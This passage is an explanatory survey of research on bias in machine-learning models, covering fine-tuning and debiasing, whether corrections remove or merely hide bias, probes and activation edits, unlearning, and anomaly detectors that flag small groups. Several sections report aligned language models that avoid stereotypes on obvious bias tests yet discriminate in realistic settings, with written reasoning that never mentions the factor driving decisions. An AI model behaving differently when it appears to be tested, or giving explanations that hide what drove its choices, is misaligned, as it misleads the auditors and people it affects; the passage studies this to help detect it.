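In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed, to study a language model that predicts a person's occupation from their biography. They altered the pre-trained model in several ways before fine-tuning, such as adding noise or applying a method for removing gender associations, but this made little difference. However strongly they applied the gender-association method, the final model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography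 originally used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

The fine-tuning data explained much more of the disparity. Across occupations, a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's true-positive rate relative to men's. But balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation hardly changed the disparities.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the work with another language model and got the same result from rebalancing, which leaves words that reveal gender in the biographies. They then found the words the model treated as most similar to "he" and "she" and deleted 75 of them. This reduced the bias in every occupation, which fits the earlier finding that label bias reaches the predictions to the extent that the features reveal group membership.

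These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Salman and colleagues planted a cue or exaggerated a stereotype, Wang and Russakovsky varied the share of women in small sets of photographs, and Steed and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of texts containing many indirect signs of gender. A developer can reasonably conclude that the fine-tuning data deserve more attention than the choice of pre-trained model, but data with equal numbers of men and women will not necessarily correct a model's bias.

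### Correcting the model first

A firm might prefer to buy a pre-trained model that its supplier has already corrected, then fine-tune it as usual on the firm's own records. The model could relearn the bias from those records.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested this with seven language models and three correction methods. One method trains on text with the gendered words swapped, so that "the doctor treated his patient" becomes "the doctor treated her patient". All three methods reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for three ordinary tasks, and gender bias rose during training in both the corrected and uncorrected models. On two of the tasks, predicting occupations and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the corrected models tended to end up more biased than the originals.

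They trace the relearning to both the texts and the labels. In the sentence task, words for men outnumbered words for women by 139,575 to 55,588. A label can add bias even when the text is harmless, for example by marking "a woman is walking" as a consequence of "a nurse is walking". The firm's old hiring decisions would add bias in the same way, since they attach unfair labels to ordinary applications.

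Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, varied the amount of bias in the new data and the number of examples, from 100 to 10,000. More examples brought back more bias, and fine-tuning could not bring bias much below the corrected model's level. They attribute the returning bias to forgetting, because ordinary fine-tuning altered parts of the network that the correction had fixed, and they propose a training method that keeps those parts closer to their corrected state. However, they measured bias by the model's preference for stereotyped sentences, which Kaneko and colleagues had found to correlate only weakly with bias in actual tasks.

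A correction can survive in part. In an earlier study, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, worked on a hate-speech detector that wrongly flagged harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They corrected the model while training it on half of a dataset, then fine-tuned it on the other half without any correction. These are the disparities in false positives, where lower is better:

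| Training | Sentences built from templates | Real posts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half only, no correction | 21.5 | 35.6 |
| Both halves, no correction | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| Both halves, correction in the first | 10.0 | 34.3 |
| Second half only, with correction | 4.8 | 18.7 |

The early correction clearly helped on the template sentences but made little difference on real posts. Correcting during the final round of training worked much better on both. Jin and colleagues also worked under favourable conditions, since both rounds used the same task and kind of data, whereas Kaneko and colleagues corrected their models on general news text. A firm that can correct only once should probably do so during the final round of training.

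### Heart rates and speech

More recent work has tested larger pre-trained models, with less encouraging results than those from the photographs of eye bags. In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the skin. They used recordings from intensive care, wristbands and smartphones, training on one source and testing on another.

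Fine-tuning reduced the average error by 74% to 80%. On the wristband data, for example, the error fell from 89.5 to 17.6 beats per minute. But the model was very inaccurate before fine-tuning. Typical heart rates in that data were around 85, so predicting zero every time would have produced about the same error.

Panchumarthi and colleagues also tried three corrections. One gave men and women equal weight, another drew more examples from whichever group had the larger error, and the third discouraged the network from encoding gender. By their own figures, all three widened the gap between men's and women's errors in three of the six pairings of training and test data, though sometimes by a trivial amount. This contradicts their claim that the corrections consistently narrowed the gap.

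The correction that favours the worse-off group had opposite effects in two of the pairings. This table gives median errors in beats per minute, and because each figure is a separate median, the gap can differ slightly from the difference between the two errors:

| Training and test data | Fine-tuning | Men's error | Women's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, then smartphone | Ordinary | 16.2 | 21.1 | 4.9 |
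| Intensive care, then smartphone | Corrective | 36.1 | 37.9 | 2.0 |
| Smartphone, then intensive care | Ordinary | 24.2 | 25.1 | 0.9 |
| Smartphone, then intensive care | Corrective | 19.0 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

The correction more than halved the gap in the smartphone test, but it did so by making the estimates much worse for everyone. In the intensive-care test, it doubled the gap while improving the estimates for both sexes. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would therefore mean choosing the less accurate model in both tests.

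In Panchumarthi and colleagues' tests, increasing model size from 19 million to a billion weights widened the gap in three pairings and narrowed it in the other three, though they also warn that larger models widen gaps. The largest change was a reduction, from 4.9 to 2.7. They compared gaps between model sizes, not before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't establish that fine-tuning itself made the model less fair.

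Speech recognition gives a clearer case of a bias that fine-tuning barely changed. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) examined networks pre-trained on up to several hundred thousand hours of audio. They attached a simple decoder to each layer to see how well its features worked for different speakers. Children and non-native speakers had higher error rates from the first layer, and the layers that recognised speech best overall also had some of the largest gaps between groups of speakers.

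The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to recognise English speech, with and without a method meant to make the features less dependent on who is speaking. Overall errors fell, but the gaps between groups stayed about the same in both versions. They conclude that the bias arises in pre-training and is hard to remove later. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because they tried only one fairness method and did not fine-tune on extra recordings of the speakers the models served worst. Still, the first-layer result suggests a reason not to train only the last layer here.

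The correct answer in these two studies is a heart rate or the words somebody spoke, so a prejudiced decision-maker has little chance to distort it. This is an advantage over most work on hiring or lending, but the corrections still had mixed results.

### Job matching

The training method can matter as well as the data. Recruitment systems often turn CVs and vacancies into embeddings and recommend the most similar pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning an embedding model for this task: binary classification, in which the model learns to predict whether two texts belong together, and knowledge distillation, in which it learns to imitate another model's numerical output.

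Yadav compared the embeddings of men's and women's biographies within each of 28 occupations. A similarity score of 1 would mean that the embeddings all pointed in the same direction. The original model scored 0.776, the binary version 0.764 and the distilled version 0.599. The binary version's small drop could be due to chance, but the distilled version's larger drop could not, so distillation appeared to push the embeddings of men's and women's biographies in the same occupation further apart.

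Yadav points out a weakness in that reading. Training can push all the embeddings further apart, including those of two men, which lowers the score even if gender has nothing to do with it. When Yadav adjusted for the overall arrangement of the embeddings, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A separate test of stereotyped sentences was also unfavorable to distillation, but only in some categories.

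The analysis also shows that the results of an embedding audit can easily seem more certain than they are. An earlier version compared every man's biography with every woman's, which produced up to 290 million pairs for one occupation. With that many pairs, a difference of 0.0046 looked like overwhelming evidence under a standard test. But each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so the pairs were not independent. Yadav's corrected test compared the 28 occupations instead.

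Neither test used recruiters' decisions, so biased hiring labels could not distort the result. For the same reason, the scores don't measure whether the model would fail to recommend a qualified woman. To find that out, a recruitment company would need to compare the candidates each version recommends.

### Language models on rows of data

Loan and benefit decisions usually depend on data in tables. Developers can turn each row into a sentence and ask a large language model for a prediction. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes decisions fairer, using standard datasets on income, rearrest and credit default.

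The first experiments used language models given only a few examples in the prompt, mostly GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Conventional models with a fairness method had 11% higher accuracy on average and scored 48% to 60% better on fairness measures. Using stronger language models did not reverse this result.

Earlier studies had reported more success with language models. Li and colleagues found that these studies used test sets with equal numbers of examples for every group and label. Using such a test set improved the language models' fairness scores by 36% to 138%. A bank does not receive equal numbers of good and bad applications from each group, so those scores are weak evidence of how a model would treat its customers.

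Fine-tuning on the full training data helped considerably. Li and colleagues tried it on the original data and on data they had first processed to reduce bias. The fine-tuned language models predicted better than the conventional methods in 37.5% of the comparisons, but were not significantly fairer in any of them. A bank that already has a conventional model therefore has no good reason to replace it with a fine-tuned language model for the sake of fairness.

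The study by Li and colleagues is the closest to the decisions that banks and courts make, but it relies most on questionable labels. They measured gaps in error rates against recorded outcomes, including rearrest, which partly reflects policing. The language studies by Steed and colleagues and Baksi and colleagues have a similar problem, because they judged detectors of abusive comments by annotators' opinions. Their occupation labels are more reliable, because the biographies state what each person does.

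The labels used for testing also affect which version of a model a developer keeps. Suppose new reviewers reassess 100 qualified applicants whom the firm had rejected because of their postcodes, and mark all of them "suitable". The firm fine-tunes its model on 50 of these applications and tests it on the other 50. The model now accepts 45 of the 50, so its accuracy is 90% on the new labels and 10% on the old ones. If the developer compares versions by their accuracy on the old records, as is common when deciding how long to train, they will keep the version from before the correction. The firm therefore needs to reserve some of its corrected labels for testing, even though that leaves fewer for training.

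## Removing a bias and hiding it

Suppose the firm fine-tunes its model and the gap between groups A and B disappears from the next audit. The model may now treat the two groups more fairly. The result may also be concealment, in which a correction lowers the measured disparity while the unfairness persists somewhere the audit doesn't reach. Concealment can take several forms:

- Labels: the auditor compares predictions with biased records, which the firm's original model matched perfectly.
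- Measure: the auditor reports a rate that happens to be equal, such as the true-positive rate at the invented benefits agency.
- Groups: the auditor compares men with women and young with old, and misses a model that turns down older women.
- Inside the model: the correction changes the model's answers in the situations the audit covers, but leaves in place an association that affects its answers elsewhere.

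An auditor can expose problems with labels, measures and groups by using better labels, more measures and smaller groups. But the audit's figures may be correct for every case the auditor tried and still not reveal an association inside the model, so detecting one requires other methods. This matters most for language models, because the same model may screen CVs for one company and summarise medical notes for another, and nobody can test every use.

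### The argument and its gap

The argument that a correction has only hidden a bias inside the model has three premises:

1. The correction changed the outputs that somebody tested.
2. The biased association is still inside the model.
3. What is inside a model can shape outputs that nobody tested.

The conclusion is that the correction hid the unfairness without removing it. The first premise is usually easy to check, but the other two need evidence. Even with that evidence, the third premise does not quite establish the conclusion, because an association that could affect an untested decision may never affect one that matters, and would then harm nobody.

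### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers first tested the second premise on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. In embeddings learned from ordinary text, "doctor" can end up closer to "man" and "nurse" closer to "woman". Several methods adjust the numbers to remove such patterns. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) found that these methods left most of the bias in the embeddings, according to *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022).

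Newer language models represent a word with different numbers in different sentences. To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. For example, they might run 1,000 biographies through the model without changing its weights and record the numbers that one layer produces for each. They then use some of the biographies to train the probe to predict gender from those numbers, and test it on the rest. If it succeeds, the layer contains information about gender.

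A probe's accuracy can mislead, because the probe may memorise its examples. A stricter measure is compression, which is how much the probe would shorten a binary message listing the genders of the 1,000 people. Without the probe, the message takes 1,000 bits, one per person. With a probe that gives the right answer a probability *p*, each gender takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.25 at *p* = 0.84. The researchers train the probe on a growing share of the data and add up the bits needed for each new batch, so a probe that needs many examples scores worse. If the total is 250 bits, the compression is 1,000/250 = 4. A score of 1 means that the probe did not shorten the message.

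*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) applied this measure to shortcuts in language tasks, not to social bias. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another often learn to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. To correct this, developers can train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, then train the main model mostly on examples that the weak model gets wrong. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *p* is the probability that the weak model gave to the right answer. With γ = 2, an easy example at *p* = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and a hard one at *p* = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.64.

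The best of these corrections raised accuracy from 38.9% to about 75% on sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut. But compression also rose, from 3.2 to 4.8, so information about the shortcut was easier to extract from the corrected model than from the original. One plausible explanation is that a model has to detect a shortcut to discount it. If so, finding the shortcut with a probe is poor evidence that a correction has failed.

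#### Retraining the last layer

Orgad and her colleagues tested whether a bias could come back. They corrected the training data in one of three ways, then fine-tuned a language model on it to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on the uncorrected data. For each occupation, they calculated the gap between women's and men's true-positive rates, then measured how strongly the gap correlated with the share of women in the occupation. A correlation of 0 would mean that the gap didn't tend to rise or fall with that share.

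| Correction to the data | Compression of gender | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Repeat biographies of the rarer gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drop biographies of the commoner gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Delete names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies cut the correlation by more than half, and retraining the last layer restored most of it, so much of the correction seems to have been in that layer. In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained only the last layer on the reduced data. The correlation fell to 0.15, with the rest of the network unchanged.

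On other measures, more of the improvement remained after retraining. One measure tested whether men and women whom the model had assigned to the same occupation were equally likely to hold it. The model trained on the reduced data scored 1.22 before retraining and 1.32 after, compared with 9.70 for the retrained uncorrected model, so nearly all the improvement remained. In a second task, the model had to decide whether a pronoun referred to, say, a physician or a secretary. Adding copies of the training sentences with women in place of men narrowed the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3, and retraining widened it only to 3.7.

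Orgad and colleagues point out that little bias returned after they deleted names and gendered words (the last row of the table). But on this measure the deletion had removed hardly any bias, so there was little to return.

Retraining on biased data has two possible sources of bias, just as fine-tuning a corrected model on a firm's old records does. The new last layer gets information about gender from the network and learns from the data to use it in a biased way. The experiment therefore measures how easily the bias can return. It doesn't show that the corrected model was still using gender in its predictions.

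### Tests that don't ask about the group

Developers put most commercial language models through alignment training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. When those people rate prejudiced answers poorly, alignment training is a form of corrective fine-tuning. It also provides the best evidence for the third premise, because researchers can compare a model's answers to questions that resemble the training with its answers to questions that don't.

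*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), a survey of this research, contrasts explicit bias, as in "women are weak", with implicit bias, which a reader has to infer, as when a story shows women crying. In psychology, implicit bias means an unconscious attitude, but for language models the distinction lies in how bias is tested. Researchers test for explicit bias by asking a model for its opinion of a group, and for implicit bias by looking for patterns in its word associations, stories or decisions.

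#### Dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using prompts that didn't mention race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and paired each with a translation into standard American English. They put each version in a sentence like "a person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They also tested tweets in the two dialects that had unrelated meanings, as real applicants' posts would, and the results were similar overall.

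They also compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. These figures show how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the question names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When the text is in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The answers about African Americans became much more positive, while the small change for dialect could be due to chance. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but larger models also showed less prejudice than smaller ones when the question named the group, and more when only the dialect revealed it. Appalachian English and garbled text did not produce the same pattern, so unusual grammar alone does not explain it.

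The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. A real court would have more evidence than one tweet, so these rates don't predict what a model would do with a full case file. But they do support the third premise, since the prejudice affected choices about people as well as the adjectives used to describe them.

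#### Word lists

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into categories. GPT-4 had done well on existing bias tests. For example, it correctly answered that there was not enough information in 98% of the questions that invited it to guess from a stereotype. The researchers then gave it a list of school subjects and asked it to write "girl" or "boy" after each. In a typical answer, five of the seven subjects marked "girl" were humanities or arts, and five of the seven marked "boy" were sciences. Their score is

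bias = (share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1,

which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Zero means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Across eight models, average scores showed a bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) reports an average of 0.38 over 12,000 tests on medical topics, with higher scores for larger models such as GPT-4o.

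Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It recommended the White candidate for the executive post more often. The decisions were generally less biased than the word associations.

The effect of alignment is clearest when researchers compare versions of the same model with different amounts of alignment training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with two small Llama models in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, and found that explicit bias fell to almost nothing while implicit bias stayed about the same. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the aligned and unaligned versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights in *Aligned but Blind*. The model's agreement with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and unpleasant things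 fell from 49.6% before alignment to 8.1% after. But when the model had to pair the words itself, the rate at which it linked "black" to those concepts rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

### Do the associations predict decisions?

Some of the word-association results have an innocent explanation, because "black" and "white" are also colours and a person may pair black with "gloomy" without thinking of race. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. They still count the colour pairings as biased because a reader could plausibly take them as racial. That may be a good reason to avoid such pairings in published text, but it doesn't show that the model would treat a man called DeShawn unfairly.

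Chance also complicates the comparison of explicit with implicit scores. Zhao and colleagues gave six models a mixed list of names and asked them to fill the blanks in sentences such as "___ is career as ___ is family". They then asked whether the models agreed with a statement of the stereotype. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Men with career, women with family: implicit | Explicit | White with good, Black with bad: implicit | Explicit |
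|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 12% | 45% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 21% | 32% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 14% | 37% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% | 38% | 46% | 1% |

A model can score 0% on the explicit test by disagreeing every time. On the implicit test, a model that filled in the blanks at random would score between 25% and 50%, depending on whether it always chose one name from each group. The gender scores are far above that range, but the race scores are within it. The race scores are therefore weak evidence that the models associate Black names with bad things, even though they are many times the explicit scores.

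#### Seven models from 2026

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2. The prompts covered seven kinds of task, from direct questions about who should get a job or resource to sentences for the model to complete. They conclude that alignment teaches models to avoid stereotypes when a prompt looks like a bias test, and that the stereotypes return when it doesn't.

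The figures only partly support the conclusion. On direct questions, the models refused 16.1% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer in 98% of the cases they answered. When they completed sentences, they refused less often (9.7%), but a smaller share of their answers was stereotyped (81.5%). GPT-5.4-mini gave the stereotyped answer to every direct question it answered and in 57.4% of sentence completions. Even if its refusals are counted as unbiased, it gave the stereotyped answer to about 77% of all direct questions and in 56% of sentences. For this model, contrary to the argument, the more obvious test found more bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the conclusion better, giving the stereotyped answer only 16% of the time when it judged which of two scenarios was more plausible.

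They also found that, when filling in blanks, the models refused 8.7% of prompts that asked them to attach insults such as "polluted" to an Indian caste, but only 1.0% of those that asked for compliments such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. If one applicant gets a place because of a flattering stereotype, another loses it, and an audit that searches only for insults would miss this harm.

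#### Hiring with realistic instructions

Tests with CVs come closer to a decision an employer might make. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on real CVs to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts contained little other context, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

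Then they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, an open model, and was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested only the simple version would have approved all these models.

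In every model and setting where a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The study strongly supports the claim that a model can pass one test and discriminate in another, but the bias it found ran opposite to the historical one. Corrective training might have overshot, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

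It also shows that word associations may be a poor guide to hiring decisions. GPT-4o linked men with careers in 81% of Zhao and colleagues' tests, yet it favoured women's CVs. The form of the decision may explain part of the difference. Karvonen and Marks had the models judge each candidate alone, while Bai and colleagues had them assign a better and a worse job to two people. Psychologists consider this kind of relative choice a more sensitive test of implicit bias. An employer should test the procedure it will use.

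Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Changing what the model uses

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing it and seeing whether the model's decisions change.

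Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had two small language models decide on invented applications for university places and jobs. Both models were biased, but not in the same direction. One, Gemma 2B, preferred White and Asian applicants, while LLaMA 3.2 3B preferred Asian and Latino applicants for jobs. To find where the models kept race, the researchers split the internal state *H* into a part *R* and everything else, then replaced *R* for one applicant *t* with *R* from another applicant *s*:

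new *H* = everything except *R* from *t* + *R* from *s*.

They searched for the *R* that would make the model decide as though the first applicant had the second one's name. The best versions did so in 74% to 85% of tests, so the models were using this part of their state. When they gave every applicant the average *R*, Gemma's bias fell by 37% to 57%. But *R* took up 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained more than race. The edit could also fail when the researchers changed the prompt format.

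Karvonen and Marks used a simpler edit and had more success. For each layer they averaged the model's activity over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction *u*, and the midpoint along that direction is a number *b*. During use, they changed the activity *v* to

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

If White candidates average 3 along *u* and Black candidates average 1, then *b* is 2, and the edit sets everyone to 2 while leaving the rest of *v* alone. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The researchers had found the directions using short artificial texts with explicit clues to race and gender, yet the edit also worked on real CVs where the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The edit lowered scores on a test of general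 knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

It isn't clear why this edit carried over to new prompts when Nguyen and Tan's often did not. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, and either difference might explain it.

#### Adding information about race

Sun and colleagues got good results by doing the opposite. They found that the aligned Llama model tended to treat "black" and "white" as colours in ambiguous prompts, and suggested that this kept it from applying the caution it had learned about race. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version on 431 examples that treated the words as racial. The share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, near the neutral 50%. Bias on explicit questions also fell, from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers they trained. The worst side effect was that some versions avoided answering about 17% of questions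 on a standard bias test, up from 0.7%.

The model had become less biased while representing race more strongly, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats the second premise as proof of unfairness. This result is compatible with the successful edits on CVs because the tasks differ. A screening model has no good reason to use a candidate's race, but a model that answers ambiguous questions may need to recognise that race is involved to avoid a stereotype.

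#### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the association itself. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to make stereotyped sentences less likely and counter-stereotyped ones more likely, with a penalty for changing how the model handles unrelated text. On StereoSet, a benchmark of such sentences, an 8-billion-weight Llama model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version 67.7% of the time before this training and 51.7% afterwards, with almost no loss of fluency. Its scores on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, also moved close to 50%.

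The changes to the original model's weights also reduced bias when applied to a version that had since been trained to follow instructions. This supports the second premise because it suggests that the later training left the earlier associations in place.

It is harder to tell whether the unlearning itself removed the bias. A score of 50% can mean that the model has no preference, or that it strongly prefers the stereotype in half the sentences and its opposite in the other half. The method also targets 50% directly. If a score on the development data drops below 50%, the program swaps the sentences to forget with those to keep and continues training. The second benchmark provides some protection against this, but both benchmarks compare sentences and don't test the model's decisions about people.

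### Telling removal from concealment

Suppose the firm now screens applications with a language model and has corrected it. These tests would help it find out whether the bias has gone, provided that it did not use the same cases to make the correction:

| Test | If the correction removed the bias | If the correction hid the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Change the description of the employer, the instructions and the share of applicants to accept | The gap stays near zero | A gap appears in some versions |
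| Replace names with indirect clues, such as dialect or college | The gap stays near zero | A gap appears |
| Swap the model's internal signal for the group between applicants | Decisions barely change | Decisions change |
| Retrain the last layer on labels that reviewers have corrected | The gap stays near zero | A gap returns |

The firm should retrain on corrected labels so that biased labels are not the obvious explanation if a gap returns. It also needs to check how many people the model accepts. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma that it was "very important" to ignore race in hiring, it went from accepting 64% of applicants to rejecting all of them, which brought its bias score to zero.

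No set of tests can cover every situation, so passing them all makes concealment less likely but doesn't rule it out. Failing a test is more informative, particularly if the test resembles the firm's own procedure. If a probe can still detect gender, that is a reason to run these tests, but the probe can't replace them.

Tests that change only a name or a dialect are very useful because the firm doesn't need to know who is truly suitable. If two applications are otherwise identical, the qualifications can't explain a different decision. But the firm's original model would have passed such a test, because it penalised postcodes and ignored names. The firm would have to change the postcode as well, and would still need to find out whether the address is relevant to the job.

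## Anomaly detectors that flag people

The firm's trouble began with its labels, but many anomaly detectors don't need labels. They score how unusual each person's features are, so a reviewer's past prejudices can't affect the scores through labels such as "suitable" or "fraud".

Prejudices in historical records can still reach anomaly detectors through the features. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, give the example of arrest counts, which racial disparities in policing can inflate for African Americans. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, describe a similar problem in child welfare. Government files reflect families' poverty and dependence on benefits, which can make those families look like high-risk anomalies.

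*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) reports that organisations use these detectors on bank transactions, social media accounts and claims to Medicare, an American public health insurance programme. *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) says anomaly scores could also determine who gets a closer look in airport immigration checks, stop-and-frisk policing and tax inspections.

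### Two ways to score a person

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data are around a person with how crowded they are around that person's nearest neighbours. Suppose six families claim 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 20 hours of childcare a week, and the detector uses each family's two nearest neighbours.

1. The nearest neighbours of the family at 20 are the ones at 14 and 13, which are 6 and 7 hours away. The average distance is 6.5.
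2. The same calculation gives 1.5 for each of those two neighbours. (If a distance is shorter than the neighbour's own distance to its second-nearest neighbour, the method uses the longer figure, which keeps the scores stable.)
3. The density around a family is 1 divided by its average distance. The score is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the family, or (1/1.5) ÷ (1/6.5) ≈ 4.3.

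A score near 1 is ordinary, and the other five families score between 0.7 and 1.3. Real detectors use many features and more neighbours.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each person's features into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the features from them. Training minimises the total rebuilding error over everyone in the data. If *x* is a person's features and *G*(*x*) the rebuilt version, the score is

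*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *G*(*x*)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the features are hours worked and hours of childcare, and most families claim five more hours than they work, to cover the journey. A simple autoencoder can store one number for each family and add 5 to get the other. For a family that works 20 hours and claims 40, the closest it can get is 27.5 and 32.5, so the score is 7.5² + 7.5² = 112.5.

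Neither calculation uses any information about fraud. An agency that investigates the highest scores is assuming that rare means risky.

### Why rarity is a poor measure of risk

The parents who work 20 hours and claim 40 might work nights and need childcare while they sleep. Suppose every night-shift family claims 20 hours more than it works. These families are as honest and as regular as the day-shift ones, but there are fewer of them. If the autoencoder can only add one fixed number of hours, training will settle on the average across all families:

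| Day families for each night family | Hours the network adds | Score of a day family | Score of a night family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 72 |
| 19 | 5.75 | 0.3 | 102 |

The night families behave identically in every row. A larger network could learn both patterns, but fitting the common one still reduces the training loss more.

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, demonstrated the effect with two simulated groups. As they made one group smaller relative to the other, its scores rose and the detector flagged a growing share of it compared with the larger group. They also tested an autoencoder on six datasets in which the majority was about four times as large as the minority. Real outliers, such as abusive tweets or customers who missed payments, made up 5% of both groups, so an accurate detector would have flagged them equally. The autoencoder was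 not given the group variable. These are its results on five of the datasets:

| Data | Minority | Majority flagged | Minority flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated group | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Tweets | Writers of African American English | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Credit card customers | Aged 25 or under | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Census incomes | Women | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Web adverts | Assigned at random | 2.9% | 3.2% |

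The adverts serve as a control because their "minority" was a random fifth of the data. Its features were no different from the majority's, and the detector flagged the two groups at about the same rate. A small group is at risk of being flagged more often only if it also differs in features that the detector uses, as the night families do.

Companies have made the same assumption without an autoencoder. Ding and colleagues write that in 2011 Google, Facebook and others tried to block users with uncommon names because they presumed the names were fake. They note that this could discriminate against people from Africa, where first names vary widely.

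A detector can also flag a small group too rarely. Ding and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of outliers, then removed up to 80% of group B at random. The autoencoder flagged the remaining members of B more often than members of A. So did an isolation forest, which splits the data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate each person from everyone else. But when the outliers resembled one another, as colluding fraudsters might, LOF flagged B less often. B's ordinary members were so spread out that its outliers no longer stood out from them, and LOF flagged more ordinary people in A instead. An agency therefore can't tell from the groups' sizes alone which group its detector treats worse.

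### What makes a group look anomalous

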